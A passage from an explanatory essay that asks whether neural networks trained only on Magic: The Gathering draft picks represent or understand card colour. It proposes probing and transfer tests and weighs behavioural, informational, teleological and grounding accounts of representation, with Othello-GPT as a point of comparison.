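A variant of DraftFM could test this on unseen cards. It would be trained on many sets, with the 23 numbers for cost and colour removed and every mana symbol and colour word deleted from the text. The remaining text would still be related to colour. For example, many blue cards cancel an opponent's spell, and many red ones deal damage. The model might learn from the picks that cards with certain kinds of text belong together. A probe for colour, fitted on cards from familiar sets, could then be tested on cards from a new one. It would have to do better than the same probe applied to the text alone, since the text might already reveal many of the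 colours.

*UrzaGPT* comes closer to testing Witten's claim, because it reports how often a model's pick belongs to one of the two most common colours in the pool. The paper calls this measure slightly inaccurate, since a card outside those colours is sometimes the right pick. Both this measure and agreement with human picks improved, up to a point, when fine-tuning could change more of the model's weights. The paper suggests that the extra capacity helps the model retain card colours.

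However, these language models receive the names of cards, and people have written a great deal about Magic. GPT-4o evidently learned about many of the cards during training. When asked about Banishing Slash, a white card, it gave the correct colour and mana cost. It also matched 43% of human picks when it received only card names, and 38% when it received the full text as well.

The smaller model, Llama-3-8B, could not identify the card Banishing Slash before it was fine-tuned on a million picks, so it may have learned some colours from the drafts. One question about one card is too little evidence to tell how many, and even an unfamiliar name can hint at a card's colour. Replacing all the names with meaningless codes would prevent the model from using these hints or anything it already knew about the cards. Counting matching colours would then fairly test whether a language model can learn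 colours from picks alone.

### A head start on new cards

One defender of Witten's claim had suggested checking whether his network would learn new cards faster than a fresh one.

The example of five colours in a ring shows how large this advantage could be. If 30% of cards are taken at random, blue cards make up 41% of the picks of a player who is drafting blue, and 6% of anybody else's. Two of the five colour pairs include blue, so the share of a blue card's takers who are drafting blue is

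(2 × 0.41) / (2 × 0.41 + 3 × 0.06) = 0.82

Suppose a network has already arranged the old cards by colour and can tell from a pool which two colours the player is drafting. It only needs to learn which of five groups the new card belongs to. After seeing ten pools whose owners took the card, it could choose the colour that most of those players were drafting, and would be right more than nine times in ten. A program that stores every pair of cards separately would instead have to fill in about 250 new entries, and ten finished pools contain only about 440 other cards, fewer than two for each entry.

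Bertram and colleagues observed such an advantage in a different kind of network. When they trained their general network on The Brothers' War, it improved much faster than a network that started from random weights, although it did not end up more accurate. But both networks received descriptions of the new cards, including their colours. The general network could apply what it had learned about blue cards to the new blue cards without first learning from the picks which ones were blue. The result therefore does not show how much a network trained on card numbers would gain.

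To test Witten's network, one could leave 20 cards out of the first round of training by removing them from every pack and pool and dropping the decisions in which somebody took one. One could then add columns and rows for these cards and train only those. Training the old weights too might reorganise the network around the new data. In Bertram and colleagues' experiment, further training on The Brothers' War reduced agreement on the familiar sets from 66.49% to 57.97%.

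The copy from the proposed probing test, trained on drafts in which picks depend only on card popularity, is a better comparison for the original network than a fresh network alone. A fresh network would also lack many things the original has learned that have nothing to do with colour, such as that it must pick a card from the pack and that some cards are much stronger than others. If the original needs far fewer examples than the copy to learn which pools a new card goes with, its arrangement of the old cards must be helping.

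Such a result would be good evidence that the network had stored more than separate pairs. It might not have arranged the cards by colour, though, since grouping them by theme or deck type could also help it learn new cards. The network would still need some picks for each new card, while a human needs only to look at it.

### Groups without names

A network might sort all its cards correctly into five groups without any information about which group is called blue. The critic in 2019 made a similar point about word2vec, arguing that people who already know what words mean read those meanings into its results.

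How much the record leaves open depends on its symmetry. Suppose that someone knows the five groups and the lift between any two of them, and also has a table with the names of the colours and their lifts. A relabelling π gives each colour the name of another, or leaves it as it is. It fits the record equally well if

lift(π(a), π(b)) = lift(a, b)

for all colours a and b. If players draft all ten colour pairs equally often, the lift depends only on whether the two colours are the same. Every relabelling then passes the test, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them. In the ring, neighbours have to remain neighbours. White can take any of the five positions, and red can go on either side of it, after which the other positions are fixed. This leaves 5 × 2 = 10 relabellings.

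More data would not reduce the number of possible arrangements, because they all predict exactly the same drafts. But little information is missing, because identifying one of 120 equally likely arrangements takes only about 6.9 bits (log₂ 120), and identifying one of ten takes 3.3. Specifying the colours of 200 cards takes about 464.

A few labelled cards are therefore enough to supply the names. If all ten pairs are equally common, this takes four cards of different colours, and the remaining group gets the fifth name. In the ring, it takes only two cards of different colours. Labelling one card as white fixes white's position, and the second label fixes the direction in which the other colours follow. When an experimenter fits a probe, the labels supply these names and also help the probe find the groups in the network's numbers.

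Real drafts are less symmetrical, so fewer relabellings fit. In Core Set 2019, players combined white and black more often than any other two colours. If this were the only difference between the ten pairs, 12 of the 120 relabellings would still fit, because white and black could swap and the other three colours could be in any order. In a ring with one especially popular pair, only two would fit. If each of the ten pairs had a different frequency, only the correct naming would fit.

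Even then, the record does not contain the colour names. One needs a second source that connects the names with drafting habits, for example by showing that white and black are the favourite combination. One can then try all 120 relabellings and keep the one with the smallest total difference between the two tables of lifts. The difference between two pairs' frequencies must also be large enough to distinguish from chance variation.

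The second source can mislead if it describes a different set. Suppose that a set promotes the five colour pairs that Guilds of Ravnica does not. These also form a ring, in the order white, blue, green, red, black. Someone using the names from one set to label the colours in the other could line up the two rings in ten ways. All ten would fit perfectly, but each would name exactly one of the five colours correctly.

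The missing names do not affect how well a network drafts, because its inputs and outputs are card numbers. Calling a group "blue" or "group 3" changes none of its picks, whereas exchanging the blue and red cards in a pool should change them, because the cards themselves are different. Names matter only when the network has to communicate with people, for instance to answer a request for a blue card. A handful of labels would then be enough if the network had already formed the right groups.

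### Why the cards go together

The record also does not show why people combine certain cards, which is a more serious gap. Blue cards occur together because they all need blue mana. But suppose cards had no mana costs, and a popular website divided them into five lists and advised players to choose two. If players followed this advice as often as they now match colours, the drafts could look the same. A network trained on them would then have the same weights in either case.

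The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if a card's colour changed. If the publisher reissued card 17 with a red symbol in place of its blue one, players who cared about mana would start to combine it with red cards. Players who followed the website would keep combining it with blue cards until somebody updated the lists. Witten's network could not respond to the new symbol, because the code for card 17 would stay the same. It would keep picking the card for blue pools until someone retrained it on new drafts.

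A rule change would cause similar trouble. If a tournament allowed every basic land to produce mana of any colour, players would have little reason to stop at two colours. A human who knew why colours matter could adapt before the first pick, but the network would keep drafting two colours because its training data contained no information about the connection between lands and mana costs.

Drafts provide especially little information about this connection because players do not need to draft basic lands. In their plots, Bertram and colleagues found five points far from all the others, for five cards that are in every set and that nobody should ever pick. These are evidently the basic lands. A network trained on drafts therefore has little opportunity to learn that blue cards go with Islands. Deck lists provide more information, because each land appears in decks with the cards that need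 it. This is why the model trained on Commander decks could replace a white card with a black one by exchanging Plains for Swamp. But even a deck list shows only that Islands and blue cards occur together, not that players use Islands to cast blue cards.

The order of events in a draft contains some causal information. Packs are random, so whether a player's first pack contains a strong blue card doesn't depend on the player's tastes. If players who opened such a card later took more blue cards than players who didn't, opening it must have caused the difference. This is better evidence of causation than the fact that blue cards share pools, which might only mean that some people like blue. It would still not show what about the first card made the others more attractive, which could be the symbol in the cost, a shared theme or a recommendation on a website.

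If a model receives card descriptions, an experimenter can at least test which property its picks depend on. *MTG Draft Assistant* accepts made-up cards, and its documentation gives the example of a Goblin that costs one red mana and one mana of any kind. The experimenter could change the red symbol to a blue one, leave the rest of the card unchanged, and compare its scores for red and blue pools. If the preference moved from red pools to blue ones, the model's picks would depend on the printed cost, the property the critic insisted on. If it hardly moved, the model would be relying on something else, such as the fact that most Goblins are red.

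The same test would be harder to interpret for DraftFM, which receives a card's cost, its colours and the colours of all its symbols as separate numbers. Changing only the cost would describe an impossible card, such as a red card with a blue cost and no other sign of red. Changing all these numbers together would show that the model uses colour, but not which of them it relies on.

A model could pass this test and still have no information about why the cost matters. It might have learned only that people with many blue symbols in their pools take more cards with blue symbols. To learn the reason from experience, it would have to play the game and sometimes be unable to cast its cards. In 2024, Bertram and colleagues judged that learning drafting and play jointly was not yet practical for card games unless the cards were strongly restricted. They mentioned a program that had done this for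 Hearthstone, another card game, with a restricted choice of cards.

### Colour words learned from text

Language models face a similar problem with colour words, because they can learn them from text without seeing any colours. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared embeddings of 18 English colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The language model BERT reached a Kendall correlation of up to 0.26. Pointwise mutual information with nearby words, which is calculated without a neural network, reached at most 0.17. Text therefore contains weak information about how colours look, and simple word counts capture part of it.

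Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, tested whether similarities alone can reveal which colour is which. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, and asked GPT-4 to rate the same colours. A program then matched the two tables of ratings without labels. It paired 91.4% of the colours correctly, compared with 11.8% for GPT-3.5 and 1.1% by chance. The standard colour map LAB reached only 4.3%, though it correlated with the human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 did (0.71 versus 0.77).

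Human colour similarities are thus irregular enough to overcome the relabelling problem if a second table is available. But GPT-4 had more information about colour than a drafting network does. It received each colour as a code specifying amounts of red, green and blue light, and its training text probably included many descriptions of colours.

Other sensory knowledge is harder to learn from text. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models trained on language alone resembled people in areas such as emotion but had "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". *The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises later work with a similar result.

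People born blind also have to learn about colours largely from what others tell them. Others can tell them that ripe bananas are yellow, that orange is closer to red than to blue, and that colour depends on light. A text about Magic can likewise state that blue cards cost blue mana, but Witten's network received only card numbers.

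## When is it right to say that a network represents or understands colour?

Two people could agree on every measurement of a drafting network and still disagree about whether it represents colour, because philosophers have proposed different conditions for representation. Some philosophers consider only what a system does. Others also consider the information in its internal states, what the system uses those states for, or how the states connect with the outside world. The card Sarkhan's Unsealing, from Core Set 2019, shows where these accounts differ.

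Players drafted this red card as if it were red-green, because it rewards large creatures. Dan Troha lists it fourth among the cards that Draftsim's users most often took first, so a network trained on those drafts would have plenty of data about it. Nobody seems to have reported how any network treats it. If a network treated it much like a true red-green card, which costs mana of both colours, one could say that the network was wrong about the card's colour, or that it was right about which cards players draft with it.

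An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that all ten colour pairs are equally popular, and that players take only cards of their two colours, in equal numbers. Ordinary red cards go equally often to players of the four pairs that include red. Sarkhan's Unsealing goes to red-green players 70% of the time and to each of the other three kinds of red player 10% of the time. The lifts are then:

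| Card | With red cards | With green cards | With white, blue or black cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red card | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Sarkhan's Unsealing | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Red-green card | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If each card is a point whose coordinates are its lifts with the five colours, Sarkhan's Unsealing is 0.87 from the red-green cards and 1.30 from the ordinary red ones, so a method that groups cards by similarity would put it with the red-green cards. Its row still differs from theirs because red-black players sometimes take it. They can cast it, but a red-green card would be useless to them.

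### Judging by the picks alone

A behavioural account requires only that the network perform well at its task. One of Witten's defenders took this position in 2019. On this account, if the task is to predict which cards Draftsim's users take, the network is right to favour Sarkhan's Unsealing for red-green pools, and there is no further question about what it represents.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a well-known difficulty for such accounts in 1981. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes his imaginary system, "Blockhead", which seems intelligent only because it has memorised an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Witten's network is far too small to store every possible draft, but it could still work like BayesBot, which looks up pairs of cards. A behavioural account would treat the two alike whenever their picks agreed.

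Looking only at a network's input can lead to the opposite mistake. Draftsim says on its website that the picks of its network, NNetBot, "aren't based on the color, keywords, text, or anything else". That is true of the input, but the network may still have learned something about colour.

### Information about colour

Informational accounts, the best known of which comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, start from natural signs. Smoke carries information about fire because the two usually occur together. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, expresses this as mutual information:

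I(X,Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If X is a card's colour and there are five equally common colours, H(X) is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a probe's average error, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once the network's numbers are known. If a probe gives every held-out card's true colour a probability of 0.8, its error is 0.32 bits, so the network's numbers carry at least 2 bits of information about colour.

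Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. Every single-colour card has one fixed colour, so its number alone carries the full 2.32 bits for anyone with a list of the cards. An untrained network also carries this information if it gives different cards different numbers. A purely informational account would therefore imply that Witten's network represented colour before it had processed any drafts.

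Harding avoids this by requiring the probe to succeed on cases it was not fitted to. With this requirement, the condition is much the same as being encoded, and an untrained drafting network fails it.

A second problem is that information cannot be wrong, whereas representation can be, a contrast drawn in *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025). The numbers for Sarkhan's Unsealing carry information about whatever they reliably go with, which in this case is appearing alongside red and green cards. An account based on information alone offers no standard by which the numbers could be mistaken about the card's colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that the difference between correct and incorrect representation is arguably central to the idea of representation.

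### Use and error

Many philosophers therefore also ask what a system does with the information. In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea argues that representations are internal states that have a usable relation to the world and interact in internal processes to perform some task. Natural selection or learning can establish the task.

Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink available at the factory that printed it. A visitor who navigates with the map uses only the information about streets, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. Using the map to soak up spilled milk would not count as using any of the information it carries.

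Yetman requires the resulting behaviour to be robust, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it, but it doesn't have to succeed. Someone who consistently reads a map the wrong way round will get lost because of what is on the map. Similarly, a network retrained to avoid blue cards whenever its pool was blue would draft badly, but it would need information about colour to avoid them. Poor agreement with human picks is therefore not enough to show that a network doesn't represent colour.

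*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise separates forming a representation from using it. Harding proposes a test in which an experimenter removes the information about a property from a layer and leaves everything else unchanged. The output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, if the experimenter removed the colours of a blue pool, the network should rate a blue card and a red card of equal strength about equally. If it started to pick weak cards instead, the edit would have damaged something other than colour.

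Harding also requires that the system be able to misrepresent the property. To test this, the experimenter changes the network's numbers to match the property's true value. If the output improves in the expected way, the network had misrepresented the property. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's conditions to a small network that compares two pairs of items. One part of the network treats two different items as the same, which helps to explain the network's wrong answer.

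A drafting network could make errors of this kind. Suppose that a rare blue card appears in only a few training pools, most of which by chance belong to red players, and the network comes to treat it as red. Grouping it with the blue cards instead would improve the network's predictions on new drafts. The network was wrong about both the card's colour and which cards it is usually drafted with, so this is an error whichever of the two the network represents.

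Representing a card's colour wrongly is also different from not representing it at all. Draftsim's users took the green card Scapeshift whatever colours they were playing, so a probe might give each colour a probability of about 20%, which is no better than a guess. For Sarkhan's Unsealing, the probe might give red and green 50% each. That answer is more definite, with only 1 bit of uncertainty, but it is partly wrong if the question is what colour is printed on the card.

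Harding's test suggests that a network whose task is to predict picks makes no error when it treats Sarkhan's Unsealing as something other than plain red. In the invented example, 70% of the people who take the card are red-green players, compared with 25% for an ordinary red card. If an experimenter changed the network's numbers so that it treated the card as plain red, its predictions would get worse, because it would underrate the card for red-green players and overrate it for everyone else who plays red.

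The test may be impossible to carry out cleanly because it requires changing colour without changing any other property, which Harding acknowledges is difficult when properties are correlated. If the network has only one set of numbers for both "red" and "goes with red cards", neither can be corrected separately.

### "Is red" or "goes with red cards"

Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem. Their usual example is a frog that snaps at flies. The brain state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food, or any small dark moving thing. These normally occur together, so the frog's ordinary behaviour doesn't show which of them the state represents. But if the frog snaps at a small dark pellet fired past it, it has made a mistake if the state represents food, but not if it represents small dark moving things.

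Sarkhan's Unsealing is a test case for the drafting network, like the pellet a frog snaps at in place of a fly. For most cards, being red and going with red cards coincide, but for this card they don't. Whether the network has made a mistake about it depends on which of the two properties the network represents.

One proposed solution is to determine a state's content from the purpose for which the state developed. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, notes that such theories explain error well but have the controversial consequence that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. A trained network also has a history, and its training objective is on record. Witten's training procedure rewarded only giving a higher probability to the card that the human took. For Sarkhan's Unsealing, it would have rewarded treating the card as close to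 red-green. This favours interpreting the network's state as "goes with red cards" rather than "is red".

However, training rewarded the network equally for tracking many different properties. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content*, a short guide to the literature, lists the main objection to these accounts: functions are too indeterminate to fix a definite content. Every adjustment that improved the network's predictions for ordinary red cards fits both descriptions, as well as "appeals to people who are drafting red" and "suits a red deck in this particular set". Only a few cards could separate these possibilities, and the data might never separate some of them.

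Another approach is to look for the property that explains the network's success. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts fail to solve the problem and proposes one based on explanation. The frog's case shows the appeal of this idea. Snapping at small dark things helped frogs survive only because the things were food.

The same reasoning gives a different result for drafting. If players followed a website's lists instead of mana costs but made the same picks, the network would predict them just as well. If the mana costs stayed the same but players began to combine cards differently, its predictions would fail. The network's success therefore depends directly on which cards people take together, and only indirectly on the mana costs that lead people to combine them.

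Yetman, following Shea, says that information can also come from a correspondence in structure, like that between a map and a city. If a network places the colours in a ring, the ring is a map of drafting habits, not of mana costs.

The answer could change if the network had a different task. Suppose a network identified cards only by number but learned to build winning decks. If it put Sarkhan's Unsealing in a green-black deck, the player could not cast the card, and treating it as red would improve the deck. The network would then have made an error about colour, or at least about which mana the card needs. It could still sensibly favour the card more in red-green decks than in other red decks, because green has more large creatures.

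One can test a network trained on picks for a similar difference by offering the card to a red-black pool and a green-black pool. A true red-green card is equally useless to both players. In the invented example, 10% of the players who take Sarkhan's Unsealing are red-black and none are green-black, so an accurate network would rate the card higher for the red-black pool. It would have learned from the picks alone that red is necessary for this card and green is only helpful, though it would have learned this only about the people who take the card.

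Beckmann and Queloz point out that a probe for "politician" may respond to "political" or "person" instead, unless the experimenter chooses the negative examples carefully. Similarly, a probe for "red" fitted only to ordinary red cards may respond to another property of the cards.

There may be no exact answer to the question of what a network represents. In a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, the philosopher Frances Egan argues that none of the existing informational or teleological accounts gives mental representations content as specific as people assume it is. But the evidence can still favour one rough description over another. For a network trained to predict picks, "goes with red cards" fits the training objective and explains the network's success better than "is red" does. Under that description, the network represents Sarkhan's Unsealing correctly.

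### Contact with the cards themselves

Grounding accounts require more than a useful internal state. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each word would lead only to other words, never to the things they stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply this problem to neural networks in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They also discuss a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the islanders' messages, then cuts the cable and begins to answer in their place, without knowing what words such as "coconut" refer to.

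Witten's network is an even purer case than the dictionary, since its input describes each card only by the cards that people pick alongside it or pass over to take it. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked, for example, how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. No similar reply is available for the drafting network, because the equivalent test would be a new card, which the network cannot accept as input.

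Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of grounding. Two of them matter little here. Communicative grounding concerns shared understanding in conversation, and epistemic grounding concerns links to a store of facts. The network may well have relational grounding, in which representations get part of their meaning from their relations to each other. But solving Harnad's problem requires referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

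In their view, sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception, is not enough because it only connects one representation to another. This is easy to accept for Magic, where "blue" stands for a kind of mana, not a visual experience. The mana symbols have different shapes, so a player who cannot see colours can still tell which cards are blue.

The network does have some connection with the real cards. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that using words to refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn these traces into stable numerical relations. A draft record contains similar traces because players read a card's mana symbols before they take it. Training on their picks then shapes the network's weights.

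But that causal chain includes everything that influenced the player, such as the card's rules text, its strength and its rating on a website. For Sarkhan's Unsealing, it includes the reward for large creatures. So the chain connects the network with the cards but does not establish that the network represents their mana symbols in particular. The case is stronger for Othello-GPT, because the moves and the rules together determine the colour of every disc, whereas no sequence of picks determines what is printed on a card.

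*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, since a model might do just as well without it. For a drafting network, the answer depends on what information it is given. Colour names would not change its picks, but mana costs would change its behaviour because they would let it deal with new cards.

### From representing to understanding

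Neither Yetman nor Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that a system with representations must also understand anything. A thermostat's sensor arguably represents the temperature of a room, but few people would say the thermostat understands heat.

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three levels of it in language models. The most basic is conceptual understanding, in which one internal feature links many appearances of the same thing. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers found in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages, and it reached its highest values only for this bridge, which suggests that it did not stand for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten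 times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

A corresponding feature for blue would have to respond to all blue cards, respond strongly only to them, and affect the picks in the expected way. Sarkhan's Unsealing would be a good test of whether a feature for green is specific to printed colour, because a feature for "goes with green cards" would respond to it too. Even a feature that met these conditions would unify much less than the bridge feature does. It would group about 50 card numbers, whereas a human player recognises blue in a symbol, a card frame, a word or an Island.

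Beckmann and Queloz also stress connections between concepts. Someone who doesn't connect "bachelor" with "unmarried" has not understood the word. For blue in Magic, the obvious connections are with Islands, blue mana and casting spells. A network trained on picks can connect blue cards with other cards, but it has hardly any data about lands and none about casting.

Beckmann and Queloz's next level is state-of-the-world understanding, in which a network connects concepts into facts and sometimes updates those facts. Othello-GPT is their example of updating. They argue that it represents the board because linear probes can read the discs from its activations, editing those activations changes its moves, and the probes' directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. The last argument is the weakest, because they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues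 had found a fainter version of it even with probes fitted to random projections of the moves.

Another objection draws on climate models. Such a model may have no variable for jet streams, yet a suitable program could find them in its calculations, and nobody would conclude that the model understands jet streams. BayesBot is similar, since one can recover the colours from its table but the program never does so. For Othello-GPT, the linear probes and the edits answer this objection fairly well. A drafting network has less need than Othello-GPT to track a changing situation, because it receives the whole pool again at every pick. The facts it might learn are fixed, such as which group card 17 belongs to.

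At the highest level, principled understanding, a system has a compact principle that connects many separate facts. A network that replaced 62,500 associations between cards with five groups and a rule for combining them would be closer to this level. But Beckmann and Queloz note that the most important connections are often explanatory, and that understanding helps an agent cope with new circumstances. The network's rule would not help it adapt to a change in how lands produce mana.

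Dividing understanding into levels lets a writer credit a network with one ability without assuming the others. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that a network may combine higher levels with crude shortcuts, as Othello-GPT seems to do near the end of a game. But readers may take "understands" in its everyday sense when the writer means only the lowest level. Witten, for example, wrote that his model understood the concept of colour. Many Magic players would have taken this to include knowing what colour does in the game, which a record of picks does not contain.

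The table applies the different accounts to networks that receive only card numbers and to Othello-GPT.

| Account | What it requires | Drafting networks | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Good performance at the task | Moderate to high agreement with human picks, but no count of matching colours | Almost no illegal moves |
| Informational | A property that a probe can read in new cases | Likely from SiameseBot's colour clusters, but no published probe | Shown with linear probes |
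| Use and function | Reliance on that information for the task | No published test | Shown by flipping and erasing discs |
| Possible error | Internal states that can be wrong and mislead the network | No published test | Shown for errors that researchers introduced |
| Referential grounding | A suitable connection with the thing itself | Indirect, through players who read the cards | Closer, because moves and rules determine the board |
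| Graded understanding | Unifying features, then connected facts, then general principles | No published test at any level | Good evidence for features and facts, but mostly local rules in place of a general principle |
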